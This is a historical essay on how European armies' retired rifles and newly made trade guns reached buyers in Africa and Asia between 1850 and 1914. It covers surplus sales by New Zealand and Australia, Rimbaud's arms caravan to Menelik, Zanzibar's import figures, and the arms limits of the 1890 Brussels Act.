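# European sales of obsolete rifles abroad and the quality gap they left

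## Infantry weapons from 1850 to 1900 and how to measure a gap

Between about 1850 and 1914, European armies changed their standard infantry rifle several times. Each change left governments with large numbers of working rifles that their soldiers no longer used. Many went to buyers in Africa and Asia, while governments tried, with mixed success, to keep the newest rifles and machine guns to themselves. A ruler could own thousands of European guns and still face a European army with better ones. The quality gap is the difference between the best weapons the seller used and the best the buyer could get.

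Governments sold their surplus (weapons an army had retired), private dealers bought and resold it, and manufacturers sold new rifles. The buyers included states such as Japan, Egypt and Greece, and African rulers such as Menelik II of Ethiopia and Samori Touré, who built an empire in West Africa.

### From the flintlock to the machine gun

The smoothbore flintlock was loaded from the front of the barrel and fired by a spark from a flint. European workshops kept making cheap new ones, called trade guns, for sale in Africa long after their own armies had adopted newer weapons. Britain's army flintlock, the "Brown Bess", dates from 1722. The American Battlefield Trust's *A Glossary of Small Arms Across Three Wars* lists it as firing three rounds a minute and accurate to about 100 yards.

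Ordinary soldiers did a little worse. In a US Army trial described in American Rifleman's *The Model 1819 Hall Rifle*, 38 men fired muskets at a target 100 yards away for ten minutes. They fired 845 shots, about 2.2 per man per minute, and a quarter hit. The musket had no sights. Its heavy round ball dropped more than 18 inches over 100 yards and 30 inches over 125, according to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The Inaccuracy of Muskets* (2013).

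Rifling, a set of spiral grooves inside the barrel, spins the bullet and steadies its flight. The best record of its benefits comes from British army trials, which Heptinstall (2016) reconstructs from War Office papers in *From Snider-Enfield, to Martini-Henry, to the Magazine Lee-Metford*. In February 1865 the army's muzzle-loading rifle, the Pattern 1853 Enfield, showed a deviation of only 1.64 feet at 500 yards. It was no quicker to load than a musket, though, and twenty shots took 6 minutes 52 seconds, just under three a minute. Rifling had increased the useful range perhaps fivefold, but the rate of fire had not improved in more than a century.

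To shoot faster, soldiers needed a breech-loader, a gun loaded from the rear of the barrel. The idea was old, and in the American trial the same company also fired John Hall's breech-loading rifle, making 1,198 shots with 36 percent hits, about twice as many hits as with the musket. But hot gas escaped where the breech opened. The French Chassepot of 1866, a breech-loader with a paper cartridge, had a rubber seal that could wear away after thirty rounds, and British testers turned it down.

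A metal cartridge case swells on firing and seals the breech, which stops gas from escaping. Doyon and Underkofler (1997), in *Military Rifles in the Age of Transition*, date the dependable version to 1865. They count at least two dozen distinct rifle mechanisms that armies and gendarmeries adopted between 1865 and 1888.

Britain's first standard breech-loader was the Snider-Enfield of 1866, an old Enfield with the rear of the barrel cut away and a hinged block fitted in its place. In a test against a target at 100 yards, it fired twenty shots in 2 minutes 46 seconds with faulty ammunition and in two minutes with good ammunition, or ten a minute. A later trial, in 1868, rated it at 14 a minute, but the account mentions no target, so that figure may be closer to a loading speed than to a rate of aimed fire. All rates of fire from this period need similar caution.

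The Martini-Henry was issued for troop trials from 1871 and formally adopted in 1874. Pushing down its lever opened the breech, threw out the spent case and cocked the rifle in one movement. Heptinstall puts it about two shots a minute ahead of the Snider in early trials, which would mean roughly 16 on the 1868 scale. An 1870 pamphlet comparing it with a rival gave 17 or 18. In the Transvaal war of 1880–81, overheating limited it to six shots a minute. There is no usable British figure for the American Remington, another single-shot breech-loader, because its cartridges kept breaking during the timed test and the testers discarded the result.

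France adopted the metal cartridge in 1874. Colonel Basile Gras altered the Chassepot rifle to take one, adding a part to pull out the empty case, and the altered rifle became known as the Gras.

All of these fired one shot per loading. A repeating rifle is a breech-loader with a magazine that holds several cartridges. Repeaters existed by 1860, but armies thought the early ones too weak or too fragile for general issue. A new propellant changed their minds. In 1884 the French chemist Paul Vieille produced a stable powder from nitrocellulose that was about three times as powerful as black powder and nearly free of smoke and residue. The French Lebel rifle of 1886 combined this powder with an eight-round magazine and a narrow 8 mm bullet. Germany and Austria-Hungary followed with small-bore repeaters in 1888, and Italy and Russia in 1891. Britain adopted the magazine rifle later named the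 Lee-Metford in December 1888, but used black powder at first because it judged the new compounds too risky.

Machine guns developed alongside rifles. A soldier fired the Gatling, designed in 1862, by turning a crank. The Maxim, from the mid-1880s, used its recoil to reload and kept firing while the gunner held the trigger and the ammunition lasted. The line between rifles and machine guns was not obvious at the time. In 1879 the War Office classed magazine rifles as "systems of machine guns" and gave the search for a magazine rifle to its Machine Gun Committee, under a vice admiral.

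| Step | Weapon | Adopted | Shots per minute | Useful range | Ammunition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothbore flintlock | Brown Bess musket | 1722 | 2–3 | 100 yards | Lead ball, black powder, flint |
| Muzzle-loading rifle | Pattern 1853 Enfield | 1853 | 3 (trial) | 500 yards | Bullet and black powder, separate percussion cap |
| Single-shot breech-loader | Snider-Enfield | 1866 | 7–14 (trials) | 500 yards | Brass-and-paper cartridge |
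| | Chassepot | 1866 | 8–15 | Sights to 1,300 yards | Paper cartridge |
| | Remington | 1867 (Denmark) | No valid trial figure | Tested at 300 yards | Metal cartridge |
| | Martini-Henry | 1874 | About 16 | 400–700 yards in volleys | Metal cartridge, .45 inch |
| | Gras | 1874 | Similar to Chassepot | Similar to Martini-Henry | Metal cartridge, 11 mm |
| Repeating rifle | Lebel | 1886 | Up to 43 (German trial) | 440 yards at one man, about 2,000 at massed troops | Smokeless cartridge, 8 mm |
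| | Lee-Metford | 1888 | One magazine in 7 seconds (demonstration) | 500 yards, volleys to 2,800 | .303 inch, black powder, later smokeless |
| Machine gun | Gatling | Designed 1862 | Several hundred | That of its cartridge | Metal cartridges in bulk |
| | Maxim | Designed 1884 | About 600 | That of its cartridge | Rifle cartridges on a belt |

The ranges also need some discounting, because they describe what the weapon could do on a firing range or against a crowd. In a British tactics handbook of 1895, soldiers were to start firing independently only within about 200 yards of the enemy. The Lebel fired 43 shots a minute in German tests at the Spandau arsenal in the winter of 1887–88, but a soldier could not have kept up that pace for long, since he had to refill the magazine one cartridge at a time. The German army's own new repeater, which burned black powder, managed only 26 in the same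 tests. The machine-gun figures are mechanical speeds and don't account for aim.

### Smoke and cartridges

The Martini-Henry's smoke put a soldier further behind a man with a Lebel than their rates of fire suggest. The slower rate alone would not have left him hopelessly behind, because a soldier seldom needs 43 shots in a minute.

Black powder produced thick white smoke with each shot. Single-shot breech-loaders tripled the rate of fire and therefore the smoke, so soldiers could not see their targets. In Japan's Satsuma rebellion of 1877, the imperial army, largely equipped with Sniders that Britain had retired and sold, fired an average of 322,150 rounds a day. Heptinstall notes that some units fought at less than ten yards because of the smoke.

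When only one side had smokeless powder, a soldier with a Lebel could stay hidden and find an opponent by the smoke from his rifle. He could also shoot further, because the new bullet left the muzzle at 2,000 feet per second or more, against about 1,490 for the Gras, and so flew flatter. A Gras bullet aimed to hit at 500 yards rose nearly eight feet on the way, so it passed over the head of anyone standing halfway, and a soldier who misjudged the distance missed. The new cartridges were also smaller and lighter, so a soldier could carry more.

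The owner of an old rifle also could not catch up by buying the new powder. Cordite, the British smokeless propellant, damaged even the modern Lee-Metford, and the India Office found that the rifle's barrels were useless after an average of 4,200 rounds. France had to fit new barrels to its old Gras rifles in 1914 so that they could fire Lebel cartridges.

Ammunition supply was the other hidden part of the gap, and probably the larger part for a buyer without factories. A muzzle-loader can fire almost any powder and a ball cast over a fire, but a breech-loader needs a cartridge of the right size, made to a fine tolerance. Such cartridges were hard to make even in industrial Britain. Jacob Snider, who invented the rifle's breech mechanism, could produce only "rough and clumsy" cartridges with his own money. His rifle misfired eight times in 270 shots and had the worst accuracy in the 1865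 trial, with five feet of deviation at 500 yards. Colonel Boxer then designed a better cartridge using the machinery of the Woolwich arsenal. Almost entirely because of the new ammunition, the deviation fell to 1.06 feet, better than the Enfield's, and a later test produced one misfire in 5,500 rounds.

The quantity of ammunition mattered as much. The Satsuma rebels had some Sniders too, but only about 3,000,000 rounds for roughly 30,000 men, while the imperial side had 63,000,000. A man firing a Snider at trial speed would use up his share of a hundred rounds in ten minutes. Midway through the campaign, the rebels put the Sniders away and went back to muzzle-loading Enfields, because the slower gun made the ammunition last. An army this short of ammunition fights with rifles a generation older than the breech-loaders it owns.

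European officers also worried about infantry running out of ammunition. Major Young, a member of the British rifle committee, wanted breech-loaders kept for "trained men on special occasions" in case ordinary infantry fired all the ammunition they carried. Prussian soldiers used about twelve rounds each at the battle of Königgrätz in 1866. By the late 1880s Colonel Slade, lecturing at Woolwich, expected soldiers with magazine rifles to need as many as 200 rounds each.

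Ammunition could determine which rifle even a rich army used. In 1886 Britain had the Enfield-Martini, an improved Martini with a smaller bore that fired faster and hit harder than the Martini-Henry. But it also had 600,000 Martini-Henrys in store and 45 million rounds that would not fit the new rifle. With another cartridge, the .303, on the way, the army gave up the Enfield-Martini and left more than 64,000 of them in store.

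### Three measures, and the case of the Gras

The gap between two armies' weapons can be measured in at least three ways. The first is the number of generations by which the buyer's weapon trails the seller's, where a generation is an advance in design large enough that armies replace what they have. The second is the weapon's age, counted in years since the seller adopted it. The third is how long the seller has had something better, counted in years since the seller began replacing the weapon.

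The Gras shows how far these can diverge. France adopted it in July 1874 and began to replace it with the Lebel in 1886, so that it had, as American Rifleman's *I Have This Old Gun* (2026) puts it, a service life of about 12 years as a mainline infantry rifle. Here is the same rifle, reaching a buyer at four different dates:

| Year the buyer gets the Gras | Generations behind France | Years since adoption | Years since replacement began |
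|---|---|---|---|
| 1877 | 0 | 3 | Not yet replaced |
| 1885 | 0 | 11 | Not yet replaced |
| 1890 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| 1900 | 1 | 26 | 14 |

The first row is a real case, since Greece adopted the Gras in 1877. A buyer in 1885 had an eleven-year-old rifle and was level with most of the French infantry, while a buyer in 1890 had a rifle only five years older but lacked the smokeless powder the French now used. Age is therefore a poor guide to the disadvantage, although it is usually the easiest figure to find. Years since replacement is a better guide to when surplus became available. The number of generations behind comes closest to what a soldier would notice, but it is a coarse measure. A buyer in 1900 scores the same as one in 1890, even though France had had ten more years to improve its cartridges and train men to use them.

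Counting generations also takes some judgment. In 1886 the Gras was four models behind the Lebel, but one generation is the fairer count. The firearms-history site Forgotten Weapons lists three French repeaters between the two, the Kropatschek models of 1878, 1884 and 1885. The first was a navy rifle, the army used the later two only as a stopgap, and all three used the same black powder as the Gras, which remained the main infantry weapon throughout.

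The starting date for the third measure is also imprecise. France chose the Lebel in 1886, began issuing it in 1887 and finished rearming in 1889, so for a year or two some French soldiers still carried the rifle their government had officially replaced.

Finally, a gap exists only relative to a particular opponent. In 1887 a ruler whose troops carried Gras rifles was a generation behind the French but level with the British, whose infantry had no magazine rifle until the end of 1888. The Gras also had a slightly flatter trajectory than the British rifle.

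## How rearmament put old rifles on the export market

Armies often kept a rifle in reserve for years after replacing it. The government sold it only when a still newer model had come in, which freed a better rifle for the reserve. It sold the old rifles by auction or tender, and a dealer repaired or altered them. A trading firm then shipped them to a port in Africa or Asia, and a caravan carried them inland to a ruler or a market.

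### From the storehouse to the dealer

Two colonial governments, New Zealand and Australia, kept unusually full records of their sales of old rifles. New Zealand began issuing Sniders in 1868 and began replacing them with Martini-Henrys in 1890. It kept both types, but by 1907 it had enough rifles in the new .303 calibre to arm its troops and fill a reserve, so it appointed three officers to decide what to do with the older ones. According to *New Zealand Arms to Afghanistan*, a history based on newspapers and government papers of the time, the officers considered dumping the whole stock at sea, but they expected the press to attack the waste and chose to sell the rifles by tender instead.

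The tender notice listed 17,469 firearms, and the cartridges on offer were spread very unevenly among them:

| Firearm | Number | Ball cartridges on offer | Cartridges per gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snider rifles and carbines | 11,320 | 150,000 | 13 |
| Martini-Henry rifles and carbines | 5,206 | 479,000 | 92 |
| Remington-Lee repeating rifles | 840 | None | 0 |
| Enfield carbines | 103 | None | 0 |

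At the Snider's trial speed, a soldier would fire thirteen rounds in one to two minutes. Even these figures are too high, because much of the powder had caked and workers broke up a large part of the ammunition before shipment. The Remington-Lees were a special case, since New Zealand had bought them in 1887 as the most modern rifles available but withdrew them a year later because their cartridges were bad.

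Bidding opened on 4 June 1907 and closed ten days later. A Manchester firm bought all the guns with the highest offer. The sale brought in about £6,000, ammunition included, so the guns sold for an average of at most 6 shillings and 10 pence each, and many came with a bayonet.

Two years earlier, Australia sold its Martini-Henrys to W. W. Greener, a well-known English gunmaker, although a Sydney dealer had offered more for some of them. In September 1905 Greener's agent offered four shillings each for about 10,500 rifles, then raised the offer to four shillings and sixpence. The dealer, Cortese, had already offered five shillings each for the 4,731 rifles held in New South Wales. According to the Australian military-history group MHHV, the defence department preferred Greener because the firm would clear every state's stores at once, and because officials trusted so reputable a firm to turn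 the rifles into sporting guns and keep them out of the South Sea islands. Choosing Greener cost the government sixpence a gun on the New South Wales rifles, or about £118. Greener eventually took 13,425 rifles for £3,020 12s 6d. The department offered the ammunition, about six and a half million rounds, separately.

Neither government could control what happened after the first sale. New Zealand's terms allowed export only to Great Britain. Captain James O'Sullivan, who ran the stores, also had the marks and serial number of every weapon recorded. He sent full details of the shipment to the War Office in London, which wrote back four months later to ask why he had sent them. In May 1909 a Calcutta newspaper reported that smugglers had carried rifles with Australian and New Zealand markings to Pathan (Pashtun) tribesmen on India's north-west frontier. The New Zealand guns had reached them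 through British second-hand dealers, who were not party to the original contract and had no reason to follow its export condition.

Rifles stamped "N.S.W." had turned up on the same frontier by 1907. Greener denied selling them, and they were traced instead to a 1902 auction in Sydney, where second-hand dealers had bought them and then smuggled them to customers overseas. The care officials took over Greener in 1905 therefore came three years too late to stop that sale. The British Empire's opponents now had its own retired rifles, although these were a generation behind the British army's magazine rifles.

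### Conversion and shipping

The largest known sale to a single firm trading in Africa took place in France in 1868, two years after the country adopted the Chassepot. The Le Havre house of Lasnier, Daumas, Lartigue & Cie bought about 600,000 old army flintlocks that the state still held, and sent almost half of them to west and west-central Africa within a year or two. Rival firms on the coast had nothing comparable to sell. When war with Prussia broke out in the summer of 1870, the French government asked for the muskets back, but only 330,000 were left in France.

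The same war also cut off the supply of new rifles. Ismail, the ruler of Egypt, had ordered 60,000 breech-loaders from the American firm Remington in 1869 and wanted 100,000 more. Dunn (1994) writes in *Remington "Rolling Blocks" in the Horn of Africa* that the American consul told him this was impossible while France was buying the firm's entire output. Ismail gave way in the hope of gaining influence in Paris, and some of the 174,000 Remingtons that reached France in 1870 and 1871 came from his order. Rearmament produced surplus for export only while Europe was at peace, because in a crisis governments wanted every gun, sometimes including the flintlocks.

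In the mid-1870s, about when the Gras rifle replaced the Chassepot, the French government sold large numbers of old percussion muskets. These muzzle-loaders fired when the hammer struck a small copper cap, which was more reliable than a flint. Dealers in Liège, Belgium, bought them and replaced the percussion locks with older flintlocks because their African customers would buy only flintlocks.

Trading companies then shipped the converted guns. A Dutch firm, the Nieuwe Afrikaansche Handels Vennootschap, was the largest on the Congo estuary, with its own ocean steamers and 50 to 60 European agents at its headquarters. From 1884 to 1888 it imported about 24,000 guns a year, most of them French army percussion muskets converted at Liège.

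Some African states bought new rifles instead of surplus ones. Dunn argues that Remington had little competition in Egypt partly because the best European breech-loaders were just entering service and their makers had few to spare. American factories had grown to supply the Civil War and needed new customers. More than 250,000 Remingtons reached Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia between 1869 and 1900, and Egypt bought most of them new.

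Many Remingtons later changed hands without any sale. Sudanese rebels captured almost 10,000 when they destroyed an Egyptian army at Shaykan in 1883. After Britain occupied Egypt, the new Egyptian army replaced its Remingtons with Martini-Henrys in the mid to late 1880s to match the rifles of British troops.

### Rimbaud's caravan

The last stage, from the coast to an inland ruler, could cost more than all the others. Its best-known record comes from the French poet Arthur Rimbaud, who had given up literature and later worked for a coffee-trading firm in Aden and the Ethiopian town of Harar. According to Muller (2016), in *Arthur Rimbaud aux confins de l'Ogadine*, Menelik, then king of Shoa in central Ethiopia, let it be known through a French resident named Labatut that he wanted to buy arms. Rimbaud's employer declined the business and suggested Rimbaud, who put in about 13,000 francs of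 his savings.

Rimbaud and Labatut still needed more money, so in May 1886 they went to Aden and got it from Jules Suel, a hotel owner who also invested in the arms trade. Lefrère and Desse write in *Un coin de table à Aden* that Suel also gave a thousand of his own rifles to Rimbaud to carry. The rifles had been sitting for months at Tadjoura, the small port on the Gulf of Aden where the caravan was assembling.

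Rimbaud described the journey in an August 1887 letter to a Cairo newspaper, translated as *To The Bosphore Égyptien*. He wrote that his caravan carried a few thousand percussion rifles and an order of tools and supplies for the king. The Danakil, who controlled the road inland, let no traveller through until they had extracted what they could, and they held him at Tadjoura for a year, though Muller puts the wait at eight months. Another caravan took fifteen months to leave. A trader named Soleillet had brought a thousand Remingtons at the same time, and after nineteen months they were still lying under the village palm trees and Soleillet was dead. Labatut also died before Rimbaud's caravan left.

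The caravan finally set out with 100 camels and 30 armed men and took about fifty days to reach the highlands. By Rimbaud's account, moving the 100 camel-loads some 500 kilometres cost 8,000 Maria Theresa thalers, the Austrian silver coins that merchants used around the Red Sea. He did not give an exact number of guns, but if the whole bill is divided among two thousand of them, carriage cost four thalers each, and among three thousand, a little under three. In Zanzibar in the same decade, a Winchester repeating rifle sold for two to two and a half thalers. Carrying an obsolete gun into Shoa probably cost more than buying a repeating rifle on the coast further south.

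Menelik was away conquering Harar when Rimbaud arrived. According to an editor's note to Menelik's letter to Rimbaud, the king accepted the old guns reluctantly and delayed payment. He had just seized the weapons the Egyptian army had left in Harar, which may help explain his reluctance. Labatut's widow then claimed a share of the money. Menelik ruled in Rimbaud's favour but sent him to collect from the governor of Harar, another twenty days' travel away. In the newspaper letter, Rimbaud wrote that he had settled his business promptly and asked to be paid in Harar because he wanted to explore the new road. Muller's version, in which Rimbaud feared he had lost everything, is easier to believe, since a trader had reasons to sound successful in print.

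Rimbaud reached Cairo with about 16,000 francs in a leather belt, 3,000 more than his stake, after about two years of work. Two of the Frenchmen in the trade with him had died. A second caravan was not feasible anyway. He reported that a ban on landing arms along the coast, a local forerunner of the 1890 treaty, had left nothing worth importing into Shoa.

### What Zanzibar imported

Rimbaud's caravan was one small delivery. The fullest series of figures for a whole market comes from Zanzibar, the island sultanate off present-day Tanzania whose merchants sent caravans into East Africa. *Firearms in the East African Hinterland* (Pawełczak 2025) compiles the figures from British consular reports. The last column below is value divided by number.

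| Year | Value of guns imported (thalers) | Number of guns | Thalers per gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1859–60 | 85,830 | 22,780 | 3.8 |
| 1864–65 | 19,280 | 4,820 | 4.0 |
| 1867–68 | 51,750 | 12,937 | 4.0 |
| 1872–73 | 12,000 | 3,000 | 4.0 |
| 1873–74 | 45,000 | 13,000 | 3.5 |
| 1876–77 | 159,790 | 79,895 (estimate) | 2.0 (assumed) |
| 1877–78 | 282,340 | 141,170 (estimate) | 2.0 (assumed) |
| 1878–79 | 266,000 | 133,000 (estimate) | 2.0 (assumed) |
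| 1888 | No clear figure | 80,000–100,000 | Unknown |

These figures cover nine years out of thirty, and fewer of them are real counts than it appears. For 1876 to 1879 the consuls recorded only the guns' total value, which Pawełczak divided by an assumed price of two thalers a gun. Three of the earlier figures work out at exactly four thalers a gun, which suggests somebody calculated them the same way. The 1888 figure comes from a dispatch dated 28 June, so it can't cover the whole year.

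The table therefore can't prove that guns became cheaper, because its gun counts are based on an assumed fall from four thalers to two. It does show that the value of imports more than tripled between 1859–60 and 1877–78, whatever each gun cost. If guns still cost four thalers in 1877–78, Zanzibar imported about 70,000 of them that year instead of 141,000, still three times the number for 1859–60. Pawełczak estimates a fivefold increase between the late 1850s and the late 1880s. His figures for 1859–60 and 1888 give an increase of between three and a half and four and a half times, but any comparison of two single years is rough, because imports varied so much from year to year.

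In the 1840s a musket that had passed inspection at the Tower of London, the mark of British army quality, cost 3.25 to 4.25 thalers on the coast. By the 1880s a Winchester repeating rifle cost less, at 2 to 2.5 thalers. The Winchesters were probably second-hand, and some may have been imitations, since a Spanish factory was making cheap copies by the 1890s.

Nobody knows how many of these guns went inland from the coast. Merchants and the sultan's own forces kept many, and the consuls did not record the others that smugglers brought in from Arabia and from Portuguese territory to the south. Older muzzle-loaders dominated the market into the 1880s. The better weapons mostly went to powerful people. Arab caravan owners carried breech-loaders or Winchesters and gave their guards older guns, and at Moshi, near Kilimanjaro, the chief's courtiers had Sniders.

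### New flintlocks from Birmingham and Liège

The consuls at Zanzibar counted all guns together, whether they were army surplus or trade guns newly made for Africa. Historians of the arms trade can easily confuse the two as well, because both were cheap and looked obsolete to Europeans. Surplus came in bursts, when an army rearmed, and its price had little to do with what the weapon had cost to make. Workshops made trade guns to order in a steady stream for as long as Africans wanted them, so European rearmament does little to explain that supply.

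Birmingham dominated the trade until the 1860s. John Goodman, chairman of the Birmingham Small Arms Company, estimated in the mid-1860s that the town sent 100,000 to 150,000 guns a year to the west coast of Africa. That is several times what Zanzibar imported in any recorded year before 1876. The work was almost entirely by hand. Separate tradesmen welded barrels, forged locks and shaped stocks, and the "gunmaker" collected the parts and had them assembled. Goodman counted 7,340 workers, not including the boys who carried parts between shops.

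Liège organised the work in much the same way, except that most of its gunmakers worked at home, helped by their families. In the late 1850s Liège gunmakers earned 12 to 17 shillings a week, compared with at least 30 for Birmingham gunmakers and 15 to 25 for Birmingham outworkers. These lower wages allowed Belgian dealers to undercut Birmingham, which they did from the 1870s.

Liège and Birmingham each had a proof house, an official workshop that test-fired barrels and stamped those that passed. Liège's tested 192,333 barrels of the types that included trade guns in 1860, and 372,581 in 1889. Birmingham's total for all barrels fell from almost 6.7 million in the 1870s to 3.9 million in the 1890s. Even Birmingham's remaining African work increasingly went to Belgium. The gunmaker Samuel Allport estimated that up to 100,000 of the 176,000 "African barrels" tested in Birmingham in 1890 went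 straight to Belgium to be assembled into guns.

The Liège dealers also wanted Birmingham barrels because African buyers took the Birmingham proof mark as a sign of quality, so a Belgian gun with a Birmingham barrel could pass for an English one. Some Belgian makers forged the marks instead, and also forged the name of Lázaro Lazarino, a Portuguese gunsmith whose flintlocks were highly regarded in Angola.

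French army surplus muskets refitted with new flintlocks in Liège were, to the customer, much the same as new trade guns. That makes it hard to say what share of Africa's gun imports came from European armies. In the Congo estuary in the mid-1880s, most probably did, because the largest importer sold mainly converted French muskets. Almost none of the guns Birmingham exported twenty years earlier were army surplus.

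### Why buyers on the Congo chose flintlocks

Africans had practical reasons to keep using the flintlock. A percussion gun is useless without caps, which had to come from Europe and often ran out, whereas flints were easy to find. A flintlock could also burn the coarse gunpowder that traders sold on the coast, and its smooth bore let it fire iron slugs, scraps of copper or stones. These are better explanations than Goodman's, which was that Africans kept the flintlock out of habit because their fathers and grandfathers had used it.

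Trade guns were also easier to repair than newer rifles, because their makers used soft wrought iron, which a village blacksmith could work much more easily than steel. In the 1850s a Hungarian trader, László Magyar, gave a smith of the Chokwe people, in what is now Angola, a musket with no lock and a French flintlock to copy. After some days the smith brought back a working gun, with the French maker's name, "Laport", engraved on his copy of the lock. There is little direct evidence of such repairs on the lower Congo itself, but the skills were common across the region.

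The British explorer Richard Burton reached a similar conclusion for Europeans. Pawełczak notes that in 1870 Burton advised travellers to the tropics to take a flintlock, preferably one they could convert into a matchlock, an even older kind of gun fired by a burning cord.

The flintlock's short range mattered less in the mangrove creeks of the estuary than on open ground. In 1868 three British boats went up Malela Creek to punish the people who had seized a trading firm's launch. The landing party burned a village without meeting resistance. As the party returned, gunmen hidden in the bush wounded six men with iron slugs, and the sailors could see nobody to shoot at.

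Much of the demand was for uses other than fighting. People on the lower Congo fired guns at weddings and above all at funerals, where the noise was supposed to drive off harmful spirits. The explorer Henry Morton Stanley reported in 1879 that a child's death called for five shots, a woman's for ten and a man's for twenty. A big smoothbore that could take a heavy charge suited this purpose better than a rifle. Chiefs also surrounded themselves with as many gunmen as they could, and in 1882 a missionary noticed that some of one chief's escort carried guns with no hammers. Traders also used the gun as a unit for pricing ivory, so a tusk might cost "five guns" payable in cloth and powder.

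Not all Africans preferred old weapons. Flintlocks suited people who lived far from any supply of caps and cartridges and who wanted noise and display as much as firepower. Menelik, who had an army to equip and rivals who owned Remingtons, took percussion guns only grudgingly. The best evidence that the demand on the Congo was real is still that Liège dealers spent money making percussion muskets more primitive. If the coast had simply been a dumping ground for unwanted European guns, they could have shipped the muskets as they were.

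### Were the guns any good?

Reports of bad guns are easy to find. Pawełczak cites an 1875 report in a missionary journal that some guns sold in East Africa fell apart after the fourth or fifth shot. That year an agent for a Hamburg trading house reported that muskets his firm had sold had killed thirty people in Kilwa, on the coast south of Zanzibar. The ruler of Usambara, a mountain kingdom inland, died of a wound from a gun that malfunctioned. A chief of the Chagga people, near Kilimanjaro, was among forty people who died when damp gunpowder exploded as they tried to dry it.

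In a 2016 book on guns in central Africa, the historian Giacomo Macola disputes the general claim that Africa received poor weapons. Pawełczak thinks the low average price and the known imports of used guns are evidence against Macola's view.

The burst guns are good evidence that some weapons were dangerous. The Hamburg agent had no motive to invent deaths caused by his own firm's muskets, although his customers may have exaggerated the number. But nobody recorded how many guns did not burst, and Zanzibar imported 13,000 in 1873–74 alone. Some accidents came from how people loaded the guns. In northern Angola, gunmen packed a heavy charge down with manioc meal to make a louder bang, and the barrels quite often burst.

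Quality also varied with the source, and retired army guns were probably better made than many of the new ones workshops produced for Africa. A missionary recalled that in the early 1860s the people of São Salvador, south of the Congo, did not trust the guns and powder on sale because they misfired too often. The 1868 purchase then brought hundreds of thousands of French army muskets to the coast, and the firm that sold them became known for good weapons. By the end of the 1870s, guns were common in São Salvador and bows had become toys.

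Low prices are weaker evidence that the rifles were poor, because surplus guns were cheap whether or not they worked well. New Zealand sold its rifles for less than seven shillings each because its army had finished using them, and men on the Indian frontier still thought them worth buying.

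## What governments refused to sell, and the treaty of 1890

Until 1890 each colonial government in Africa made its own rules about selling guns, and dealers could often evade them by landing the guns in a neighbouring colony. That July, seventeen governments agreed on one set of rules for most of the continent in the General Act of Brussels, a treaty against the slave trade. Its arms articles let traders sell Africans nothing better than an unrifled flintlock, so the quality gap, which had been a by-product of European rearmament, became a legal requirement.

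### Local rules before 1890

In southern Africa, such rules went back at least to the Sand River Convention of 1852, in which Britain promised not to sell arms near the Boer settlers' South African Republic. For part of the later history, Miers (1971), in *Notes on the Arms Trade and Government Policy in Southern Africa*, relies on an 1888 memorandum by Guy Dawnay, a sportsman who knew the region well and complained that others escaped the regulations he had to obey.

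British rules did not apply at Delagoa Bay, the Portuguese harbour at what is now Maputo, where a British consul noted a demand for breech-loaders in 1879. Few Africans could afford breech-loaders, and most of the trade was in cheap guns. In 1890 the gunmakers of Liège had 300,000 to 400,000 of these cheap guns in stock at five or six francs each, about four shillings, and described them as shoddy goods that they could sell only in Africa.

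Officials also had to decide which Africans to arm. In 1889 the British authorities dealt with an application for 8,000 guns, enough for all the people of Khama, a ruler in what is now Botswana.

Britain and France were negotiating over the Red Sea arms trade two years before the Brussels conference met. Qatar Digital Library's *Restrictions on the trade in arms, &c., on the Red Sea*, a British memorandum of May 1887, contains a draft convention under which nobody could import arms for trade without a licence. Its definition of arms included spears, bows and arrows. The preamble gave the convention's purpose as controlling the arms traffic and did not mention slavery. The Government of India wanted to regulate the traffic, but Hogg, one of the officials consulted, thought the convention would be worthless unless both powers also agreed to oppose licences for trade.

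Local controls could not work for long while neighbouring ports still allowed the arms trade. In 1886 Britain and Germany each accused the other of letting arms into its colonies. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, thought a complete ban would have to cover the whole continent and was therefore impossible.

### The arms articles

The signatories were thirteen European powers, including the Ottoman Empire, and the United States, Persia, Zanzibar and the Congo State, whose sovereign was the king of the Belgians. Zanzibar's signature was less independent than it looks. The text in the U.S. Government's *General Act—Slave Trade* lists the sultan's two delegates as Sir John Kirk, who also represented Britain, and William Göhring, who also represented Germany.

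Article VIII of the 1890 treaty prohibited the import of firearms, "especially of rifles and improved weapons", and of powder, balls and cartridges. The ban covered Africa from 20° north to 22° south and islands within 100 nautical miles of the coast. Egypt, Algeria and Morocco lay north of the zone, while Natal, the Cape and Delagoa Bay lay south of it. Liège could therefore go on supplying Delagoa Bay legally.

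Article IX set out how guns could enter legally. An importer had to deposit them, at his own cost and risk, in a public warehouse under government control, and needed permission to take anything out. Officials had to refuse permission for "arms of precision", the term used in the British text that The London Gazette printed in May 1892. These included rifles, magazine guns and breech-loaders, whole or in parts, and their cartridges and caps. Private warehouses could open at seaports, but only for flintlocks and ordinary powder.

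The only goods traders could withdraw for sale were unrifled flintlocks and the common gunpowder known as trade powder. The local authorities decided where traders could sell them and had to exclude any region where the slave trade went on. Every six months traders had to report where the guns and powder had gone and how much remained in store.

A traveller could have a better weapon if his government declared that it was for his own defence. Other private individuals had to give a sufficient guarantee that they would not pass the weapon on. Officials stamped and registered each gun and issued a five-year permit, which they could renew or revoke. The article did not mention race, but officials decided whose guarantee was sufficient.

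| Who wanted the gun | What they could have | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A colonial government, for its own forces | Any weapon | None |
| An inland power that had joined the treaty | Any weapon, shipped through a neighbour's port | A declaration that the arms were not for sale |
| A traveller, or a person with a guarantee | A weapon for personal use | A stamp and a five-year permit |
| A customer outside the slave-trade regions | An unrifled flintlock and trade powder | Local approval of the region |
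| A customer in a slave-trade region | Nothing | |

The article also ruled out percussion muskets, so the Liège dealers who converted them to flintlocks to suit buyers on the Congo would now have had to do so whatever the buyers preferred.

The Act set the legal limit at the flintlock, which in 1890 was three generations behind the French army's Lebel. Surplus Gras rifles were only one generation behind. The gap under the Act would also keep growing, because the limit stayed fixed as European rifles improved, whereas a ruler who bought surplus moved up a generation each time a European army rearmed.

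The signatories promised to enforce the ban only as far as "the present state of their frontiers" allowed. Article XIII required them to stop "at least" improved arms and cartridges at inland borders. The arms articles were to run for twelve years and then renew for two years at a time unless a party gave notice or asked for changes.

### Slave trade or empire

The reason given in the Act is that firearms had played a "pernicious and preponderating part" in slave raiding and in wars between African peoples, and that Africans could not survive without restrictions. Miers notes that humanitarians of the time believed this. The ban on selling even flintlocks in slave-trade regions fits their view, since an old smoothbore was little threat to a colonial army but was enough for raiding a village.

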